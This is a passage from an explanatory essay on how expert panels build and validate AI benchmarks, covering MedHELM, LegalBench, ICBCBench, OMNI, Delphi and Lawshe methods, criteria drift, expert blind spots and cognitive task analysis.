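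Narrowing therefore suits a test of minimum safety better than a test of good counselling. Experts can agree that a chatbot should ask a suicidal user directly about suicidal thoughts. But a checklist may miss whether the chatbot asked at the right moment and in a way that encouraged an honest reply, because that depends on the whole conversation. To find out how much VERA-MH misses, Spring Health could ask outside clinicians who have never seen the rubric to judge whether each conversation was safe, then compare their judgments with the rubric's results.

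### Reporting the spread of views

A benchmark can also keep the disagreement and report it. Jafari and colleagues recommend publishing how reliable the ratings are on each factor, because some factors' ratings may be reliable enough to average when others' aren't. In *What Users Cannot See*, for example, two experts' kappa was 0.80 on the "Soothe" scale but 0.40 on "Endorse". Jafari and colleagues also want experts to state their clinical outlook before they start, so that developers can see how people with each outlook rated a model. Answers the experts disagree on would go to a person for review.

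Reporting the share of experts who find each answer acceptable is most useful when an average would hide a split. Suppose ten experts all give one model's answer a 3, while five give another model's answer a 1 and five give it a 5. Both answers average 3, but half the panel considers the second one very bad. MYCIN's evaluators used a similar measure in 1979 when they counted how many specialists accepted each prescription.

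The drawback is the cost of using several raters with each outlook, which is necessary to separate an outlook from one person's habits. Jafari and colleagues had one rater per outlook. A developer could also publicise only the results from the experts who rated its model highest, unless the benchmark's owner always published all the results.

Developers who need a single ranking can check whether it depends on the experts' outlooks. If raters like A, B and C all rank the same model first, their disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If their top models differ, the benchmark's developers should publish the separate rankings, and a crisis line could then give more weight to the clinicians whose priorities match its own. Jafari and colleagues measured how much the psychiatrists disagreed about each of the four models but did not publish each psychiatrist's ranking. They have released the individual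 ratings, so other researchers can work out the rankings.

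## Panels that pool several specialisms: MedHELM, LegalBench and ICBCBench

The psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbots' answers shared a profession, but many tasks require knowledge that no single profession has. A hospital discharge plan, for example, tells a patient which medicines to take at home, what to watch for and when to see a doctor again. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse each know part of what makes the plan safe. If a benchmark asks models to write discharge plans, all three should help judge them, and the benchmark's builder has to decide how to combine their opinions.

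### Choosing the panel

A builder can find out which specialisms a task needs by listing its steps and asking who does each one in practice. For the discharge plan, the physician decides on treatment and follow-up, the pharmacist checks doses and interactions, and the nurse knows whether a patient who lives alone can manage the instructions. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* gives an example from outside medicine, news about a disputed military strike. A former policymaker may best understand the official signals, an investigative journalist can pick out first-hand reporting, and an academic can supply the history.

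A short trial is better evidence of competence than the usual licences and years of practice, because the benchmark's builder can plant errors in a few answers and see which candidates find them.

Independence is harder to check. Forum AI, which supplies expert panels, argues that AI companies can't be trusted to evaluate their own work, though it has a commercial interest in that argument. It uses only named experts with reputations to protect. Naming experts probably makes a panel harder to pressure, but well-known experts may be reluctant to approve an answer that contradicts what they have published. A simpler precaution is for benchmark builders to disclose who paid the experts and keep anyone who helped make the test from judging its quality.

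Each specialism needs at least two people, so that one person's habits aren't mistaken for the profession's view. The rest of the panel can also outvote a small specialism on its own subject. The panel for *Child rearing knowledge and practice scales for women with epilepsy* had 15 nurses, four neurologists, four paediatricians and two gynaecologists. If all four neurologists had rejected a question about seizures and everyone else had approved it, it would still have had 84% support.

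A panel doesn't necessarily need equal numbers from each specialism. *Development of the global climate crisis risk perception scale (GCCRP-S)* describes a panel chosen for "conceptual diversity rather than disciplinary symmetry". Nurses may well deserve more votes on a questionnaire about child care, but the builder should choose that balance deliberately rather than let it depend on who returns the forms.

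### How an average hides a dosing error

Suppose a patient with an irregular heartbeat takes digoxin. A model's discharge plan adds a second heart drug, amiodarone, but leaves the digoxin dose unchanged. Amiodarone can raise digoxin in the blood to a toxic level, so the digoxin dose should usually be cut by about half. The physician, who is thinking about follow-up, misses the interaction, and so does the nurse. Another model writes a safe plan with clumsy instructions. The three experts rate both plans from 1 to 5.

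| | Plan with the dosing error | Safe but clumsy plan |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 5 | 4 |
| Pharmacist | 1 | 4 |
| Nurse | 5 | 3 |
| **Average** | **3.67** | **3.67** |
| **Median** | **5** | **4** |
| **Lowest rating** | **1** | **3** |

The plans have the same average rating, and the dangerous one has the higher median. Only comparing their lowest ratings puts them in the right order. The usual reliability checks would make things worse, because the pharmacist looks like an outlier whose ratings lower the panel's agreement. Builders should therefore measure agreement within each specialism as well as across the whole panel.

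Letting any expert veto an answer has a drawback too, because more sound answers get rejected. If each of the three experts wrongly rejects 10% of sound plans, independently of the others, the panel will reject 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of them. A panel of ten would reject about 65%.

It is better to give each specialist the criteria in their own field. The pharmacist would mark doses and interactions, the nurse whether the patient can follow the plan, and the physician treatment and follow-up. A serious dosing error, confirmed by a second pharmacist, would fail the plan whatever its other marks. A nurse who has seen the harm a dangerous dose does might still notice one, so anyone should be able to refer a problem outside their own criteria to the right specialist.

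### The Delphi method

Before anyone rates answers, the panel has to agree on the criteria. A meeting is a risky way to do this, since a nurse may not want to contradict a senior physician, and the first person to speak can set the direction. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with rounds of questionnaires:

1. Each expert privately rates every proposed criterion, for example from 1 to 9 for importance, and gives reasons.
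2. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the ratings and reasons without names.
3. The experts rate the criteria again, and may keep or change their earlier ratings. The coordinator can repeat the last two steps.
4. The panel adopts a criterion if it reaches a threshold fixed before the first round, such as 75% of experts rating it 7 or higher.

Anonymity protects junior members from senior ones and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. Fixing the threshold in advance stops the organisers from choosing one that their preferred criteria pass.

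The method can also produce artificial agreement. Experts who see that their ratings are far from the group's may move closer because they are busy or doubt themselves, without having heard a better argument. Dropouts can have the same effect. If 8 of 12 experts rate a criterion 7 or higher, support is 67%, which is below the threshold. If two of the four dissenters don't return the next questionnaire and nobody else changes their rating, support rises to 8 out of 10, or 80%, and the criterion passes.

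Publishing the first-round ratings and the number of dropouts lets readers see both effects. The coordinator can also ask anyone who changes a rating to explain why.

Mixed panels have a further problem with anonymity. If the only objection to a criterion comes from the only pharmacist, the others need to know that a pharmacist wrote it. Organisers could label comments by profession, but in a small panel this would also reveal the author. This is another reason to recruit more than one person from each specialism.

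### Lawshe's content validity ratio

The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simpler way of deciding which items to keep. Each expert calls an item "essential", "useful but not essential" or "not essential". If $n$ of the $N$ experts call it essential, the content validity ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. According to *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale*, Lawshe's table requires at least 0.62 for a panel of 10. If 8 of the 10 call an item essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.60, and the item just fails. Nine votes give 0.80, so an item needs at least nine to pass.

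Larger panels need a smaller majority to accept an item. *Development of a novel Electrical Industry Safety Risk Index (EISRI)*, a Delphi study with 30 experts, used a cut-off of 0.33, which an item reaches with 20 votes. An item can therefore pass with 67% support from a large panel but fail with 80% support from a small one.

This makes sense if the cut-offs are meant to rule out luck. If every expert tossed a coin, at least 8 out of 10 would vote "essential" 5.5% of the time, and at least 20 out of 30 would do so 4.9% of the time, just above and just below the 5% limit that researchers commonly use. But Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, point out that nobody reported how the original cut-offs were calculated. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, recalculated them to correct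 and extend the table. The difference between 0.60 and 0.62 therefore shouldn't be given much importance, and doing better than coin tosses is a low standard for experts.

The result also depends on what the experts are asked. Another common measure, the content validity index, is the share of experts who rate an item's relevance 3 or 4 out of 4. With six or more experts, an item usually needs an index of at least 0.78, so it passes if 8 of 10 experts give it one of those ratings.

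*The content validity index* (2006) reports that researchers then summarise the index for a whole test in two ways. Some average the items' values, while others calculate the share of items that every expert supported. Suppose a test has ten items and each of ten experts objects to a different one. The average is 0.90, but the share with unanimous support is zero. A reader who sees only "content validity 0.90" can't tell that every item drew an objection.

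Neither measure accounts for which experts reject an item. In the epilepsy panel example, an item that all four neurologists rejected and the other 21 panelists accepted would have a Lawshe ratio of (21 − 12.5) / 12.5 = 0.68, which is high enough even for a panel of 10. Like the ratings of GDPval's tasks, both measures apply only to items already on the list, so an important item could be missing even when the scores are high.

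### MedHELM's map of medical work

For *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked their experts directly about missing items. They wanted a set of benchmarks that covered medical work more fully than licensing exams do, so they began by mapping that work. They took tasks from an earlier review of medical AI studies and sorted them with one clinician's help. Their draft map had 98 tasks, such as checking drug interactions, in 21 groups under five headings.

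Twenty-nine clinicians from 14 specialties then completed a roughly half-hour survey. They placed each of the 21 groups under one of the five headings, and 96.7% of their choices matched the developers'. They also rated how well the map covered routine medical tasks, giving it an average of 4.21 out of 5, and wrote 107 comments. The developers used the comments to expand the map to 121 tasks in 22 groups.

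Bedi and colleagues take the 96.7% as a sign that the map reflects how healthcare professionals think about their work, but it is weak evidence because many of the groups' names make the heading obvious. Almost anyone would put "Scheduling Resources and Staff" under "Administration and Workflow". The comments were more useful, since they helped the researchers add 23 tasks, nearly a quarter of the original number. They also suggest the draft had larger gaps than a rating of 4.21 implies.

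The panel was less varied than its 14 specialties suggest. Nine of its 29 members were in internal medicine, six specialties had one member each, and 26 members worked at Stanford. Critics of MYCIN's first test had made the same complaint about its raters, who were also from Stanford.

A more important gap is that all 29 were practising physicians, according to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the version in *Nature Medicine*, yet the map includes nursing plans, drug interactions, staff schedules and billing codes. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says administrators and informatics researchers helped gather the use cases. But no nurse, pharmacist or billing specialist took part in the survey that checked whether the list was complete. Models scored lowest on administration and workflow (0.53 to 0.63 on a scale of 0 to 1), the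 area physicians are probably least qualified to check.

MedHELM has at least one benchmark for each of its 22 groups of tasks, which its developers call complete coverage, but 15 of the groups have only one. A model's score on "planning care", for example, may come from a single dataset. Several of the administrative datasets come from Stanford's own clinics.

MedHELM used clinicians again to check its model graders. Twenty clinicians rated 56 answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity, with at least two rating each answer. A "jury" of three models rated the same answers. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, was 0.43 between clinicians and 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians' average. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury agreed with the clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with one another, but the 95% confidence interval for the jury's figure runs from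 0.10 to 0.69, which is too wide to support that conclusion. The jury's agreement was higher than the clinicians' on patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52) and lower on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46).

The 0.43 is also the reliability of two clinicians' ratings averaged together. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single clinician's reliability would be about 0.27, close to the psychiatrists' best figures. Every clinician rated all three qualities whatever their specialty, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in specialty, like the pharmacist's in the discharge example.

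### LegalBench's shared scheme of legal reasoning

LegalBench, an influential early benchmark for legal language models, had lawyers contribute the tasks themselves, whereas MedHELM's physicians commented on a list that other people had drawn up. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) published an open call for tasks in August 2022 and advertised it on mailing lists and at conferences. They checked submissions for legal correctness and added existing datasets, including some that legal scholars had labelled by hand for their own research and never released. The benchmark has 162 tasks from 36 sources, and the contributors became co-authors.

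Lawyers and computer scientists needed a common way to describe these tasks, because computer scientists tended to call anything involving legal text "legal reasoning", while lawyers distinguish several skills. LegalBench therefore based its scheme on IRAC, a framework American law students learn for analysing a case, in which they find the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. LegalBench made each step a type of task and added two more types, interpreting legal texts and understanding legal arguments.

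In one example task, the model receives the rule that, in American law, the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods and the common law governs contracts for services and land. It then has to say which law covers Alice's sale of her bike to Bob. The conclusion requires only the answer "the Code", while the application also requires an explanation, which gets two separate marks. The explanation is "correct" if it has no errors, and it contains "analysis" if it makes the necessary inference, in this case that a bike is a good. An explanation that restates the rule and gives the right answer can be correct but contain no analysis.

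This distinction shows what lawyers add. A computer scientist might accept the shorter explanation because nothing in it is false, but a law examiner would mark it down. LegalBench also recorded such expectations in answer guides, which list the required inferences and common mistakes so that people without legal training can follow the marking.

The open call made coverage depend on who responded and which datasets already existed. Of the 162 tasks, 118 involve interpretation and only five involve recalling a rule. Contracts and corporate law dominate, most of the law is American, and evidence law has a single task. Guha and colleagues acknowledge this skew. They left out questions on which "reasonable minds may differ", so contributors from different fields of law never had to settle a disagreement. Each task tests a single step, although a lawyer has to carry out all the steps on the same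 facts.

Some later legal benchmarks take their answers from the records that courts publish with their decisions, which gives them thousands of cases without paying lawyers to label them. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) warns that the text the model reads sometimes contains the answer, so a high score may only show that the model can find it. A lawyer checking the answers could easily miss this, but a computer scientist can detect it by searching the text for the answer's keywords, or by removing them and running the model again. Other legal benchmarks use rubrics, including PLawBench, a 2026 benchmark of legal practice cited in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026).

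### ICBCBench puts a model between two groups of experts

ICBCBench tests AI agents that research financial questions and write reports. Li, Tang and colleagues (*ICBCBench*, 2026) built it with more than 50 experts from over 40 organisations, led by the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. The experts came from banks, securities firms, asset managers and universities. The public version has 80 questions with short, checkable answers and 40 report-writing tasks.

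The experts worked mainly on the reports. The builders collected 6,376 requests that staff at financial institutions had made to research tools, picked about 100 and used GPT-5.4 to turn them into clear assignments. They drew another 100 from published research reports, again with GPT-5.4, and experts wrote 18 more. At least three specialists in the relevant area reviewed each of the 218 candidates, and the builders kept the 40 with the best feedback and scores.

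Each task has its own 100-point rubric, typically with 12 to 16 detailed criteria. Financial experts wrote a draft, GPT-5.4 refined it, at least three other experts reviewed it, and the organisers settled the final version. The advantage of having experts rather than a model write the first draft is that experts choose what matters. But GPT-5.4 could drop an unusual requirement, and reviewers who saw only the refined version would have no reason to think anything was missing. Showing them the original draft as well would solve this with little extra work.

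To test the rubrics, Li and colleagues had more than 30 experts score reports by five AI agents. Each expert chose up to five questions in their own field. The discharge plan needs the same division of labour, but with experts assigned to separate criteria instead of whole tasks. Experts agreed on which of two reports was better 71.1% of the time, and their scores for the same report differed by an average of 15.4 points out of 100. The benchmark uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as its grader, and in this test model graders matched the experts' preferences 72.9% of the time.

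These figures are too favourable because Li and colleagues first removed the cases in which the experts' ICC was below zero, to avoid penalising the model graders for inconsistent human marks. Removing the cases with the worst disagreement raises the measured agreement regardless of the rubric's quality. The final comparison covers 15 questions from an initial pool of 60. It would be fairer to report the figures before and after the removal and explain what the experts disagreed about.

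Li and colleagues also found that model graders' scores differed from one another by only 5.8 points, which they call "super-human scoring stability", but the graders would also give similar scores if they all missed the same things.

The short-answer questions suggest what the rubrics may miss. Grok 3 DeepSearch scored 56.4 for its English reports but answered only 10% of the English questions correctly. The two scores are on different scales, so the gap between them isn't meaningful, but systems often rank differently on the two parts. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that a report can read like an analyst's work while its facts are unreliable. The rubric counts for 80% of the report score, while the quality of the sources and whether they support the claims count for 10% each. A well-organised report can therefore get no points for source support and still score well, much as averaging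 three ratings hid the dosing error.

### A ten-item tool for clinicians

In October 2026, a group led from Flinders University in Australia published OMNI, a set of ten questions that clinicians can use to rate any AI output about health (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*). The questions cover accuracy, safety, recognition of uncertainty, completeness, clarity, empathy, awareness of context, references, following instructions and avoiding coercion.

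They first drafted six broad questions from 69 publications, with HealthBench as a main influence. A panel of 23 then revised them in three rounds by email. The panel included physicians, pharmacists, psychologists, health administrators and AI researchers, a wider mix than in MedHELM's survey. It split the broad questions so that safety and empathy, for example, were rated separately. It also replaced a scale from −10 to +10 with four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", plus "not applicable".

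Like a Delphi study, the process had several rounds and a consensus rule fixed in advance. Consensus meant that nobody raised a substantive objection, so an expert who had doubts but said nothing counted as agreeing. All 23 panelists were also investigators on the study, which gave them a reason to want it to proceed. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may "conflate silence or deference with genuine agreement". Asking each panelist to approve or reject every question privately would have reduced this risk with little extra work.

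OMNI's scoring partly addresses the averaging problem. For each question, the rater starts at "strongly disagree" and moves up only if the output meets the conditions for the next level, so the worst flaw sets the rating. An output that recommends a toxic dose can't earn a good safety rating just because the rest of its advice is cautious. The rater still has to recognise the dose as toxic, which depends on who is rating.

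Fifteen clinicians tried the tool on 250 outputs and gave 9,600 ratings. Two raters chose exactly the same option between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, depending on the type of output. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the two positive options and the two negative ones, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%, so many of the disagreements were only about the degree to which an output was good or bad. But the higher figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because two raters would agree about 74% of the time by chance if 85% of ratings were positive, 10% negative and 5% "not applicable".

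The study also reports Gwet's AC2 values of 0.49 to 0.80. AC2 corrects for chance agreement, gives partial credit for near misses and is less sensitive than kappa to lopsided ratings. These values can't be compared directly with the kappas for other benchmarks, most of which give no partial credit.

People from several professions designed OMNI, but only one profession rated each type of output. General medical practitioners rated answers to questions from Reddit, pharmacists rated images, videos and answers to pharmacy questions, and oncologists rated letters between doctors. The agreement figures therefore don't show whether a pharmacist and a physician would rate the same output alike. All 15 raters said they would use OMNI again or recommend it, but they were also investigators on the study. A stronger test would have physicians, pharmacists and nurses who had no part in designing the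 tool rate the same discharge plans, including some with dosing errors.

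## What experts, lay users and models each ask of an answer

The panels behind MedHELM, LegalBench and ICBCBench consisted of professionals. The patients and clients who would act on the answers had no say in the criteria, and in ICBCBench a model rewrote the experts' drafts. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher et al., 2026) compares the criteria that experts, lay users and models write for the same tasks.

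They recruited five dietitians, who averaged 12 years' experience, and five mathematics teachers, who averaged 8. They also recruited ten lay users, five who had received professional advice on their diet and five who had received help from a tutor or teaching assistant. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same work. Each field had three tasks. People first read a task and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three models' answers and spent about 15 minutes adding and revising criteria.

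### Three kinds of criteria

The table paraphrases some of the results.

| Task | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a sweet breakfast cereal suits someone managing their blood sugar | Suggest cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugars and their possible effects |
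| Suggest diets for a man who wants to lose weight and gain muscle | Leave out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting | Give examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |
| Give a hint for a half-solved equation | Offer another approach, such as finding a common denominator first | Go through the solution from the start and show where the student is | Guide the student without solving the whole problem |

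The experts drew on knowledge that was not in the task, while the lay users wanted answers they could follow and use. The models mostly turned the request into a checklist. Their criterion on weight loss is sensible, but it leaves the grader to decide which diets are harmful, and a benchmark builder needs a dietitian to make that judgement.

Part of this difference comes from the instructions. The models got a short prompt that required one-sentence, true-or-false statements and gave no advice on how to approach the task. Newer models with better prompts would probably write more specific criteria.

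Specific criteria can also be wrong or disputed. Some dietitians might accept intermittent fasting, and nobody had the five review one another's criteria. In one of the mathematics tasks, two cars set off towards each other from cities 120 miles apart, at 40 and 60 miles an hour. A student writes 40t = 60t and gets t = 40/60. One teacher's criterion required the answer to point out that the student had divided instead of subtracting. The student did make that mistake, but subtracting gives t = 0, which would mean the cars meet as they set off. The more basic mistake is the equation, which should be 40t + 60t = 120. The teacher may have covered this in another criterion, but an answer could meet the criterion about subtracting and still leave the student with the wrong equation.

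### What changed after people saw answers

The next table shows the average number of criteria of certain types that each person or model wrote in nutrition, before and after seeing the answers.

| Type of criterion | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0, then 4.2 | 5.4, then 2.4 | 10.0, then 6.4 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | 0, then 0 | 1.2, then 0.2 |
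| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
| Understandable wording | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

The second number counts only new or revised criteria, so a fall doesn't mean that people withdrew what they had written before.

At first, only the dietitians wanted answers to include questions for the user, for example about past diets or preferences. The models never wrote such a criterion for nutrition. One of HealthBench's seven themes tests whether a model recognizes that the user has left something out, and a rubric written by these models would have missed that skill. The dietitians wrote nothing about clear wording until they had read some answers, after which it became one of their main concerns.

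Each group had five people, so the exact averages mean little. Szymanski and colleagues also did not test whether any group's criteria led to better scores.

### Criteria drift

Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this kind of change "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine people who built products with language models use EvalGen, a tool for creating automatic checks of a model's output. The model had to pick up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Participants marked its answers as good or bad while they worked out what to check.

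Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of mistake, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for instance, had required every item the model picked to be a proper noun. After seeing answers that broke this rule to varying degrees, both wanted to require only that most items were. People also had to mark answers to find out what their criteria were, even though they needed criteria to do the marking.

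Adding a criterion for an unforeseen mistake is learning. Changing "all" to "most" in a criterion may be learning too, if the original was unreasonable, but it may also mean accepting worse work because the model produced a lot of it.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depend on the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces new kinds of output. They compare this with the law, where judges keep refining standards as new cases arrive. But their participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study can't show whether drift slows after a few hours.

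### How a criterion can excuse a gap

People notice what an answer contains more easily than what it lacks. Suppose a dietitian would want five things from an answer about the cereal, including a question about whether the user takes insulin. An answer with only the other four would score 80%. But if someone writes the criteria by listing what that answer does well, it scores 100%, and a better model gets no credit for asking about insulin.

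Szymanski and colleagues found signs that reading answers influenced the criteria of experts, lay users and models. The three groups' criteria became more alike once they had read the same answers, and the influence was clearest among the models. For example, one dietitian required the sugar content from the start, but a model added a similar criterion only after an answer had included it.

People were also more critical than the models. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion excluding both. The models' new criteria described what the answers already contained and sometimes contradicted the experts. When a student asked for hints without the answer, a teacher wanted the hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps. A dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", but a model's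 criterion called for explaining it.

Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the change was refinement and how much was adjustment to these particular answers. Everyone saw the same three answers to each task. Showing half the participants a different set would have helped, because criteria that appeared in both halves would be less likely to depend on how one model tends to answer.

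This dependence can also make a benchmark unfair. The criterion about paleo diets catches a mistake that one model made, but another model could recommend an equally poor diet and lose no points. Benchmark builders can limit the problem by revising the criteria on trial answers from several models, then freezing them before the real test. They should also keep the original criteria so readers can see whether a standard became stricter or looser.

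### A staged workflow

Szymanski and colleagues propose bringing in each group at the point where its criteria are most useful:

1. **Experts before any answers exist.** They read only the task and set standards from their professional knowledge.
2. **Models at the same stage.** They list the basic requirements in the task, without seeing any answers that could influence them.
3. **Models as drafting assistants.** They help people turn a vague preference into a statement that a grader can apply.
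4. **Experts again, if there is money.** They read answers slowly and note errors and omissions, instead of giving quick scores or rankings.
5. **Lay users while trying out the product.** They judge whether they can follow and use the answers, in sessions that developers would probably hold anyway.

They also suggest leaving some criteria broad on purpose, to mark points that people should discuss before anyone scores them.

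The order makes sense because an expert can't recover a first impression of the task after reading three answers to it. But the second expert stage matters more than "if there is money" implies, because reading real answers can reveal errors that nobody foresaw, such as the wrong doses that HealthBench's rubrics mostly missed. In the third step, as in ICBCBench, a model may drop an unusual requirement.

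Nobody has tried the whole workflow on a working system. Its first step also assumes that experts can write down what matters to them, and research on expertise gives reasons to doubt that they can.

### Steps that experts no longer notice

A learner works through a task one deliberate step at a time and can usually recall the steps. With practice, many steps become automatic and hard to recall. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) argues that this change, together with a preference for efficient methods, makes experts poor judges of what beginners find hard.

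Their main evidence comes from school algebra. Solving 3x + 5 = 26 requires the same arithmetic as finding the price of one book when three identical books and a $5 pen cost $26 in total. In two samples of American ninth-graders who had taken a year of algebra, pupils solved over half of such verbal problems but less than 30% of the equations. A pupil can solve the verbal problem without knowing any algebra, by subtracting $5 from $26 and dividing by three.

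Teachers ranked six types of problem by how hard pupils would find them. The 39 high school teachers thought algebra story problems were the hardest, since pupils would have to translate them into equations first. The correlation between their ranking and the pupils' results was zero. For 30 middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, it was 0.73.

The two groups of teachers also differ in other ways, such as the age of their pupils. But *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, a study of 48 trainee teachers, found that those who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to see equations as a necessary first step, whatever their programme or teaching plans. This makes mathematical training a more likely explanation than the teachers' jobs.

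Experts can miss what confuses beginners, which is a good reason to include lay users. A mathematician can tell whether an explanation is correct, but may not notice that it skips the step where most pupils get lost.

Experts also leave out much of their work when they describe it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) recorded three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. The researchers compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps they had compiled with the help of three more surgeons.

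| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average share left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

On average, the teachers mentioned only about 40% of the list. They explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, for only 13% of the actions. They also left out nearly three-quarters of the decisions, which a benchmark of professional judgement most needs to capture. However, the sample is tiny, and some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention.

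A rubric can have the same gaps. A dietitian might write that an answer about Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, should encourage fibre between flare-ups. In her clinic she would first check whether the patient's bowel had narrowed, because fibrous food can block a narrowed bowel. She may do this so routinely that she never thinks to write it down. ProfBench's chemists left out knowledge that other chemists could supply when marking, but a grader can't apply a requirement that is missing from the rubric altogether.

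### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods for recovering these missing steps. The armed forces used it before surgeons did. An interviewer takes several experts through a task, one at a time, and asks about the order of steps, the decisions, the reasons for them and what can go wrong. Many interviewers use the critical decision method, where the expert revisits a difficult real case. According to the review *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, researchers often combine interviews with watching experts at work or having them think aloud. The experts then agree on one description, sometimes through a form of the Delphi method.

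The cricothyrotomy study also tested this remedy. The same three experts gave 44% of the steps when interviewed without prompts and 66% with prompts. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* found a similar advantage for another operation, inserting a temporary tube to carry blood past a damaged artery in the thigh. Cognitive task analysis produced descriptions about 70% more complete than surgeons' unaided recall.

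Even with prompts, each expert missed about a third of the steps, so one good interview isn't enough. If three experts each gave 66% of the steps and their omissions were independent, together they would miss 0.34³, or about 4%. Three unprompted experts, at 44% each, would miss about 18%. The true figures are probably higher, because experts are likely to leave out many of the same steps, having learned to do them without thinking. A builder who can't afford trained interviewers would still gain a lot from having three people write criteria separately and then compare them.

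More complete descriptions also seem to improve training. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants. In the trials that could be combined, surgical trainees taught from these descriptions scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge and 2.06 higher on technique than trainees taught in the usual way. If scores follow a normal curve, a gain of 1.36 puts the average trainee ahead of about 91% of the comparison group.

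Each of those averages comes from only four small trials, and Edwards and colleagues had some concern about bias. Two trials with medical students found no improvement in technique, perhaps because the students lacked the experience to use the detail. The results are also about teaching, so they only indirectly support using the method for benchmarks.

Surgeons use expert interviews to build rating scales. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from a European and an American surgical society, recommends asking for examples of good and bad performance at each step, common errors and the step that matters most to the patient. The process usually requires more than 15 experts and takes three to six months. That may be reasonable for an operation that surgeons will assess for years, but it would be hard to repeat for each of the 44 occupations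 GDPval covers. A shorter version would keep two of the method's questions: "What would you check before answering?" and "What would make you change your advice?"

### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

Real projects often have much less of their experts' time. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) followed a team at a private American university from June to August 2025. Three developers were building InstructAI, a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. Szymanski joined the team as an observer, watched it work for 70.8 hours, and interviewed the developers and the teaching consultants who helped them.

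The developers first wanted examples of good advice, both to train the chatbot and to judge its answers. Their plan changed three times:

- They hoped to record real consultations, but recording required consent, might have discouraged lecturers from coming and could have damaged the trust that the service relied on.
- They staged some consultations instead. They found only four participants, and the transcripts were full of hesitations and didn't resemble typed chat.
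- They built a simulator in which a model played a lecturer with a problem. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, typed replies when it suited them and produced over 130 conversations.
- That was too few for training, so the developers used a model to generate 1,000 synthetic conversations in the same style. For lack of time, they did not check these directly before training on them.

Each change was understandable, but together they moved the chatbot further from what consultants do. By the end, it was learning from a model that imitated experts answering a model. The developers checked the simulator's questions using a model grader and criteria that one developer had written. The grader rated the questions good to excellent, but one consultant complained that the problems kept repeating.

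The developers first drafted the marking criteria from online guides to good teaching advice. They found the draft too generic and held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts edited the draft, compared a model grader's scores with their own opinions and then tried the chatbot. They clarified wording and adjusted scales but made no large changes.

The experts started from someone else's list, which the staged workflow would avoid, and they couldn't see how an edit affected the grader's scores. Their small changes are therefore not evidence that the draft was nearly right. One developer guessed that expert input would improve the criteria from six out of ten to nine, but nobody measured this.

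The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, which meant reading whole conversations, deciding which criteria applied and justifying every rating. The work soon proved too tedious, so the developers took over, believing the workshops had taught them how the experts would judge. They also adjusted the model grader's prompt until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. This made the developers' opinions part of the standard, although they had brought in experts because they didn't know enough about teaching. Having both groups separately rate a small set of answers would have shown whether the developers were good substitutes for the experts.

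They also considered dropping criteria on which most answers scored perfectly, since these didn't separate their chatbot from a standard GPT model. Dropping them makes comparisons more efficient but can remove essential requirements. For example, if the criterion on protecting a lecturer's confidentiality were dropped because every current model meets it, the test would miss a later version that doesn't.

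### Fatigue, confusion and ownership

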